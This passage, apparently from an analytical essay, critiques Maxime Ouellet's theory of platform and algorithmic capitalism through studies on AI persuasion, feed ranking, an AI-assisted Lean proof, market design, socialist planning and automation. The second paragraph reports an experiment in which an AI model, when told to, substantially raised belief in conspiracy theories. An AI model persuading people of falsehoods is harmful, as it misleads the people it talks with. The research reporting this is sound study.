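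Open argument persuades largely because it contains information. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, compared AI systems with professional canvassers and champion debaters, among others, in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive, apparently because they could supply more information faster. Coached experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. Tailoring messages to individuals seems to matter less than critics of profiling often fear. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that tailored messages persuade much better than one generic message.

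All this counts against Ouellet's claim that repetition and echo have replaced argument. People still respond to reasons, or at least to a large supply of apparent reasons, though these need not be true. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue for or against the theory, and it could substantially raise or lower average belief. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

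Truth did have a clear advantage when participants wrote mock social media posts. Conversations that debunked a theory improved the posts considerably, while conversations that promoted one had little effect. This suggests that people are more easily led to believe falsehoods than to pass them on. But no platform ranked these posts and no other users could like them, so the experiment did not test Ouellet's claim about circulation, which concerns what happens after someone posts.

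Chatbot experiments have a similar limit, because a chatbot answers one person, whereas a feed selects which of thousands of posts each person sees, and writers learn from it what will attract an audience. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested feed ranking directly in an experiment published in *Science* in 2025. For ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign, they used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 people, showing them more or fewer posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic principles. Participants felt colder towards the other party when they saw more of these posts and warmer when they saw fewer, in either case by a little over two points on a 100-point scale.

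The result supports Ouellet more than the chatbot studies do, because the researchers changed people's feelings without presenting any argument of their own. Two points is a small effect, though it came after only ten days. An experiment of this kind also can't measure how feeds affect a whole society, which is the effect Ouellet cares about most. If ranking has made politicians angrier or newspapers more sensational, it has done so for everyone in the study, so comparing the groups won't reveal it.

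### Correlation, causes and a proof by AI

In his 2021 texts, Ouellet also contrasts machine learning with modern science, which tests hypotheses. He describes machine learning as "pure induction", which finds patterns in data without explaining their causes. He cites a 2008 article by Chris Anderson, then editor of *Wired*, who announced the end of theory and wrote that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves. Ouellet worries most about the political consequence. Police who can predict where burglaries will happen, for example, may send patrols there without asking why people steal.

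In *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, Ouellet traces the automation of knowledge to the mathematician Alan Turing. David Hilbert had asked whether a mechanical procedure could settle every mathematical question. Turing imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and proved that no single machine of this kind can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. Ouellet overstates this result when he writes that one can never determine whether a machine will stop, since for many programs it is easy to tell. More broadly, Ouellet argues that Turing's machine replaced human intuition as the foundation of mathematics.

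Mathematics has since provided a good test of the claim about induction. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Experts had already vetted the statement of the conjecture in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several independently written programs accepted the proof.

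Computers had already checked trillions of cases of the hypothesis without finding an exception, but mathematicians rightly still treated the question as open because this evidence was inductive. The new proof is deductive, with each step following from earlier ones by fixed rules. A neural network may learn from examples, but it can evidently learn to reason deductively, so "pure induction" no longer accurately describes what AI can do. The proof doesn't show that AI can find the causes of burglary, because mathematics isn't about causes. A police force can still rely on correlations, and Ouellet's criticism still applies to institutions that choose to use AI in that way, but he can't present the choice as a limit of the technology.

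Ouellet also continues to ask who decides what knowledge is for. He borrows the idea of a "monopoly of knowledge" from the Canadian historian Harold Innis and argues that the GAFAM are acquiring one because only they have enough data and computing power. Governments help pay for it. Ouellet cites a 2019 estimate by IRIS, a Quebec research institute, that Ottawa and Quebec had together invested C$1.6 billion in AI laboratories, business incubators and similar facilities since 2017. He expects the companies to patent the most promising results and hire the researchers trained at public expense.

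The Riemann proof fits this picture only in part. A private company's system found it, and some of the independent checking also depended on that company. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But the proof was public, and dozens of people compiled it themselves. Finding such a proof may require resources that few organisations have, but many more can check it. Mathematicians had also wanted this answer for more than 160 years, so the company did not come up with the problem. Still, a company that has computing power others lack can decide which of mathematicians' other questions to work on next.

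KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026), published two days after the release, noted that nobody had yet understood the proof. This comes close to what Ouellet calls "operational" knowledge, which works without anyone needing to interpret it. He also thinks such knowledge makes critical and historical thinking seem superfluous, but the Lean and Mathlib communities, in the same statement that certified the proof, looked forward to explaining its new ideas.

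### The public sphere he wants to defend

Ouellet's argument assumes that automation is taking away valuable institutions in which citizens could reason about their common life. Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno of the Frankfurt School give a reason to doubt this in a passage that Ouellet quotes. They held that a society's shared ways of thinking express the unity of community and domination, not simply solidarity. Applied to the public sphere, this means that the property-owning men who dominated the early parliaments could mistake their own interests for everyone's.

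Ouellet, who grants that his picture is an ideal type, would probably reply that critical theory has to compare a society with the ideals it professes. Campaigners for women's suffrage could do this because parliaments claimed to represent the people. An algorithm that predicts what people will do involves no such claim, so its critics have no professed ideal to judge it by. This is a strong defence of the ideal, but it doesn't show that public debate has declined. To show that, Ouellet would need to compare real debates from before and after the platforms emerged, including who could take part in them.

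Some evidence of this kind might go against Ouellet. In their introduction to the 2017 volume, George and Hübner report the media scholar Peter Dahlgren's view that everyday participation online helps people form a civic identity and later speak in public. They mention #StopCultureDuViol, a campaign against rape culture in Quebec that used Facebook and Twitter. They also warn that uses which look liberating often remain tied to the dominant companies' power. Ouellet would surely add that the platforms' algorithms determined how many people saw the campaign. But newspaper owners once had similar power over which causes reached the public, so private control of the channel can't by itself explain why the newer public sphere should be worse than the old one.

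## Promises that digital technology will perfect markets or end capitalism

Ouellet criticises optimists on the right and the left. Some promise that computers will free the individual or perfect the market, others that computers will let society plan its economy without capitalists. International agencies hope that sensors and data will help them manage ecological disasters as they happen. He answers them all in much the same way, arguing that a technology's form embodies the social relations that produced it, so more powerful machines won't achieve any of these aims by themselves.

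### Freedom through the computer

John Perry Barlow, a lyricist for the Grateful Dead, wrote the best-known statement of the promise of personal freedom. In a 1996 declaration, he told governments that they had no sovereignty in cyberspace, where people would be able to express any belief without fear of coercion. The British critics Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron had already named this outlook the "Californian ideology". They pointed out that its believers credited entrepreneurs with creating an industry that owed much to public money.

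The promise appealed to people partly because computers had frightened them. Ouellet recalls that the American historian Lewis Mumford wrote when large corporations had begun to automate their factories. Mumford called a society organised like a machine a "megamachine", and many protesters saw the computer as its symbol. A cheap personal computer seemed like the opposite. It let many people publish without owning a press, though most of them now publish through a few platforms.

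Ouellet also says that the Californian ideology rests on connectionism, the approach to AI that uses neural networks. This is hard to believe, since the first Macintosh ran no neural network and its buyers didn't need to know about them. He may mean that both involve the idea of order emerging without anyone in charge, but that similarity doesn't show that the ideology rests on connectionism.

In *The AI Fix*, Martineau and Durand Folco (2023) describe how the promise changed after the 2008 financial crisis, when Silicon Valley began offering gig work to the unemployed, health apps in place of accessible healthcare, and "connectivity" to the isolated. They cite Ouellet's 2016 book in support, so he and these opponents agree on this point.

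### Markets guided by data

Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge argued in *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data* (2018) that price is a crude guide to what people want, because it reduces everything about a good to one number. A data-rich market can match people on many features at once. On the ride-sharing service BlaBlaCar, for instance, passengers can choose a driver partly by how much the driver likes to talk.

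In Ouellet's summary, Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge argue that platforms perfectly embody Hayek's ideal of a self-regulating market and so overcome the contradictions of capitalism. But Hayek admired prices because they let people act on very little information, and a market that collects everyone's detailed preferences gives up that advantage. Mayer-Schönberger and Ramge also saw that a few firms could come to control such markets, and proposed making large companies share some of their data with smaller rivals.

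Ouellet's main objection is that platforms remain hierarchies, because algorithms do the coordinating. The kidney exchanges that Alvin Roth helped design offer a test of this claim. Roth, an economist who shared the 2012 Nobel prize, is one of the engineers who, according to Ouellet, came to treat the market as something they could program. The exchanges serve patients who have a willing but incompatible donor. Software does all the matching, looking for swaps in which each donor gives a kidney to another pair's patient. Price plays no part, since American law forbids the sale of kidneys. Yet no company uses the exchange to collect a rent from patients, and doctors and ethicists can argue openly about who should have priority.

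Coordination by algorithm doesn't by itself produce the kind of hierarchy Ouellet objects to. Who writes the rules, and whether the people subject to them can contest them, matters more. Sellers on Amazon mostly can't contest Amazon's rules, so his description of the company is right, though not quite for the reason he gives.

### Planning with Walmart's computers

The left-wing promise goes back to a debate of the 1930s and 1940s. The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist state could use markets without private owners. A planning board would announce prices for machinery and other capital goods, watch for shortages and surpluses, and adjust the prices until both disappeared. Managers would set the price of each product at the cost of making one more unit. Hayek replied that no board could gather the knowledge this required. According to Ouellet, some later socialists came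 to see this obstacle as mainly technical, and so thought big data and AI might remove it.

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski suggest that a democratic society could plan its economy, since Walmart already moves goods among thousands of shops by planning, without its departments bidding against each other. They contrast Walmart with Sears, which went bankrupt after its chief executive made its departments compete. A sceptic could answer that Walmart plans inside a market, where it learns what shoppers want from what they pay for, and that a planned economy would need another way to find out.

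Other writers put more weight on abundance. Paul Mason argues in *Postcapitalism* (2015) that anyone can copy information at almost no cost, which undermines prices and lets people produce things together without pay, as they do on Wikipedia. Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019) adds cheap solar power and other new technologies to the argument. Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams want the left to demand full automation, a shorter working week and a basic income.

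Mason starts from a premise close to Ouellet's claim that the time needed to reproduce knowledge tends towards zero. But Mason thinks companies will struggle to keep charging for knowledge that is free to copy, whereas Ouellet thinks they work so hard to restrict access to it because it is free to copy. The size and wealth of the platforms so far support Ouellet's view.

Ouellet accuses this whole group of repeating orthodox Marxism's mistake of believing that unlimited growth in productive power would lead automatically to socialism. He quotes Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, who think AI may well lead to a capitalism that continues without humans. Their warning is useful because a fully automated factory can still be privately owned. But the charge is unfair to Srnicek and Williams, who state plainly in the manifesto Ouellet cites that technology will never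 be sufficient without political action.

Ouellet makes a better objection in *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, which is that these writers treat the big firms' technology as neutral, as if a new owner could simply put it to better use. He includes Cédric Durand, whose account of predatory platforms he drew on in the same year.

### Managing the ecological crisis in real time

The ecological promise is more modest and in some ways harder to reject, because a town that learns of a flood six hours earlier can evacuate more people, whatever caused the flood. Ouellet lists several such projects. The World Bank's Open Data for Resilience Initiative uses data to help people cope with natural disasters, and a United Nations project uses robots, connected sensors and other new technologies for sustainable development. Volunteer networks use social media and digital maps in humanitarian emergencies.

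In his 2020 article, Ouellet argues that algorithmic governance is presented as a way to "manage" environmental problems in real time, while it gives capital a new way to increase its value. He also argues that cybernetic capitalism dissolves the boundary between living and non-living things by treating both as sources of information. In *CORMERAIS Franck (dir.). Capitalocène et plateformes. Hommage à Bernard Stiegler*, Mathy (2023) reviews the journal issue in which the article appeared and highlights Ouellet's description of platforms as "extractivist". Platforms turn everything they can into data, which they then have to exploit, much as a mining company has to exploit a deposit. In Mathy's reading, this means that a society can hardly resolve the ecological crisis without also dealing with platform capitalism.

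The comparison with mining is partly literal. Mathy reports that another contributor, Fabrice Flipo, stresses that platforms depend heavily on extractive industries, despite talk of "dematerialisation". Flood warnings also don't reduce the emissions that make floods worse. Ouellet is right to object when a government pays for sensors and approves new oil fields in the same year.

Not all of his examples fit the theory. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, which he lists, organises volunteers who trace roads and buildings from satellite images onto a free map. They did this after the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, and rescuers could use the map without paying anyone. Working with data also doesn't mean giving up on explaining what causes things. Climate scientists use huge datasets and some of the world's largest computers to work out why the planet is warming.

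### What he takes from Feenberg and Postone

In the 2024 critique, Ouellet sorts theories of technology with a scheme from Andrew Feenberg, a philosopher who studied with Herbert Marcuse of the Frankfurt School:

- Determinists hold that technology is neutral and advances by itself, for the good of humanity.
- Instrumentalists also hold that it is neutral, but say its effects depend on how people use it. Ouellet puts liberal AI ethics here.
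- Substantivists, such as Martin Heidegger and Jacques Ellul, hold that modern technology has values built into it. It forms an autonomous system that turns nature and people into resources.
- Critical theorists agree that technology carries values, but trace them to the social relations of capitalism.

Ouellet is a critical theorist who takes his account of the built-in values from Moishe Postone. Under capitalism, wealth takes the form of value, which depends on labour time. Postone thought traditional socialists wanted to distribute wealth more fairly but didn't question this form. Ouellet applies this criticism to Lange, whose socialist managers would still work with capitalist categories.

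A warehouse scanner illustrates this point, though the example is not Ouellet's. It counts the seconds between items because its designers wanted more work from each paid hour. If the state takes over the warehouse but keeps the scanner and its targets, the workers' day will stay the same under the new owner.

Ouellet also attributes the spread of such values to competition, which forces each firm to match its rivals' productivity. Firms adopt the same techniques until their separate tools form one general system, which he identifies with Mumford's megamachine. For Mumford, the first megamachine was the strict hierarchy of workers who built the pyramids in ancient Egypt with very simple tools. This social machine came before the technical one, and Ouellet thinks capital came before AI in the same way.

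Feenberg is more hopeful than Ouellet's summary suggests. One of his favourite cases is the Minitel, a terminal that the French state gave to households in the 1980s for looking up telephone numbers and other information. Users turned it into a chat service, which its planners hadn't intended. Feenberg thinks people can change the values in a technology by using and redesigning it. This view gives little support to Ouellet's claim that AI is a "specifically capitalist" technology.

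### Do origins decide later uses?

Ouellet relies heavily on the history of cybernetics, which the military funded in its early years. He quotes the historian Steve Heims, who called its theory of knowledge conservative and mechanistic. Ouellet goes further and says cybernetics aimed to neutralise every form of radical political change.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, doesn't fit this description. After the Second World War, he publicly refused to help the military build missiles, and in *Cybernetics* he rejected the belief that free competition regulates itself. Socialists also used cybernetics. In 1971, Salvador Allende's government in Chile hired the British cybernetician Stafford Beer to help run its nationalised industries. Beer's project, Cybersyn, linked factories by telex, and the government used the network to keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners in 1972.

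Cybersyn also provides some evidence for Ouellet, because a socialist government changed the system's purpose more easily than the working habits of the people who built it. Eden Medina, who wrote its history, found that workers had much less part in designing it than Beer had hoped, and that some of its engineers dealt mainly with managers.

As *Revendiquer le salariat ou comment court-circuiter le cycle d’accumulation du capital* notes, volunteers first developed free software such as Linux, and Google and Facebook now depend on it. This suggests that a technology's origins, whether military or volunteer, don't permanently determine who uses it or for what. It seems more useful to ask what a particular design makes easy and how hard it would be to change. For example, a scanner designed to speed up workers has few other uses, unlike an operating system.

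### Digital sobriety and common norms

Ouellet quotes Durand Folco and Martineau's claim that the problem is not AI in itself but the capitalist social relation that surrounds it and determines much of its path. He replies that this amounts to treating technology as neutral.

They would deny it. In *Des logiques algorithmiques au service du capital et contre la démocratie*, Berthier's (2024) interview with them both, Durand Folco said that AI algorithms are not neutral because they learn from data shaped by past injustice. Software used in parole decisions, for example, may lead to more refusals for Black prisoners. Ouellet calls algorithms non-neutral for a different reason. He thinks such decisions belong to law and judgment rather than prediction, so his objection would stand even if better data removed the racial bias. His opponents partly agree. In the same interview, Durand Folco called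 for red lines that keep opaque or life-changing decisions in human hands.

Their practical proposal also seems inconsistent with the charge that they treat technology as neutral. They want "technosobriety", which means limiting digital infrastructure, no longer constantly replacing devices and software, and giving up digital tools where they aren't essential. They would keep some computers and AI after capitalism, for purposes that citizens had debated. Someone who thought only the ownership of technology mattered would have no reason to scale it back. Ouellet acknowledges the proposal and calls it a form of degrowth.

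Ouellet doubts that further technical and economic development can emancipate anyone, and says that the scientific consensus on ecology weighs against a technological answer to capitalist growth. His account of the consensus is too simple, since the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change found that solar and wind power, as well as lower demand, could cut emissions substantially.

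Ouellet's 2021 article on algorithmic governance ends more hopefully. He writes that defending society is the condition for "re-instrumentalising" the development of communication technology, or making it a tool again, and subjecting it to common norms. He thus concedes most of his opponents' practical point, because if a society can do this, the technology's capitalist form isn't final and much depends on the social relations around it.

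It doesn't concede the theoretical one, because he speaks of governing the *development* of technology. A society with different norms might build different machines instead of taking over the ones it has. This position is consistent and close to Feenberg's. But Durand Folco and Martineau could accept it too, and because Ouellet never says which existing systems he would keep, redesign or scrap, readers can't tell how far the two sides disagree.

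### Automation and jobs

The fear that automation will abolish work dates back to the early days of cybernetics. In 1949 Wiener wrote to the head of the American car workers' union to warn of mass unemployment. In the title of his chapter in *Big Data et société* (Mondoux and Ménard, 2018), Ouellet asks whether big data and AI are leading to "an economy without jobs and a democracy without citizens", a phrase he took from Robert McChesney and John Nichols, who had used it in 2016.

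Three years later, Ouellet called the answer hypothetical and cited his own chapter. This doesn't necessarily mean he had changed his mind, since the title had ended with a question mark. He was much surer about working conditions, writing that AI development in its present form leads "inevitably" to precarious work for most digital workers.

The choice between replacement and precarity leaves out the danger that software can shut newcomers out of a profession. Suppose a company keeps all its accountants but gives software the work it would once have given to new graduates. The accountants may keep good jobs, but newcomers can't get in, and a count of layoffs wouldn't show this.

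"Inevitably" is also too strong. In 2021 the British Supreme Court ruled that Uber drivers were workers, with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The ruling changed the terms of their work even though Uber kept its algorithm. Ouellet, who defends courts and legislation, has good reason to welcome the ruling.

### Remedies

Ouellet says much less about remedies than about causes. At the end of the 2024 critique, he rejects Durand Folco and Martineau's proposed "critical virtue ethics" as too abstract. He would instead start from each society's existing norms and use them to create institutions that protect it from "technocapitalism". In support, he cites the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, who combines the ideas of Marx and the economic historian Karl Polanyi. Durand Folco and Martineau also use her theory of capitalism.

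Polanyi described how societies protect themselves when markets start to destroy them. Trade unions and factory laws were examples of this, but he thought fascism was also a response to the failures of market society. Anyone who appeals to existing norms therefore needs a way to choose among them. Ouellet could look for one in Freitag's modern institutions, where citizens can argue about a norm before it binds them, but he doesn't develop the idea into a policy.

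*Revendiquer le salariat ou comment court-circuiter le cycle d'accumulation du capital* attributes a more concrete proposal to Ouellet's 2016 book, a mass withdrawal from commercial networks. The article gives no page reference, and neither his 2021 article on algorithmic governance nor his 2024 critique repeats the proposal, so it may not be his settled view. A mass withdrawal would also be hard to carry out. Durand Folco told Berthier that when Meta blocked news in Canada, not everyone left, and many people copied the text of articles or shared images of them on the same platforms.

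The article itself argues for paying users. Its models are the campaigns for wages for housework and for students, which demanded pay for activities that were not recognised as work. It concedes that paying people to "like" posts would be absurd, and instead supports a "contributory income", an idea of the philosopher Bernard Stiegler, for people who acquire and share knowledge, for example by writing free software or making educational videos. It favours this over a universal basic income, which it warns governments could use as an excuse to cut public services.

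It also reports the objection that wages could turn even more of life into a commodity. Ouellet's theory strengthens this objection, because he complains that platforms quantify friendship and conversation, and a wage for online activity would quantify them further. Stiegler's version might partly avoid the problem if a public body set the rules and also paid for contributions made outside the platforms.

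Taxation fits the theory of rent better, since a tax on income from restricted access takes money from the owner without putting a price on anyone's speech. But it would leave automated steering in place, and governments would come to depend on the revenue. Foreign pressure is a more immediate difficulty. Canada's Parliament passed a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies in 2024. In June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, the government announced it would repeal the tax because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it.
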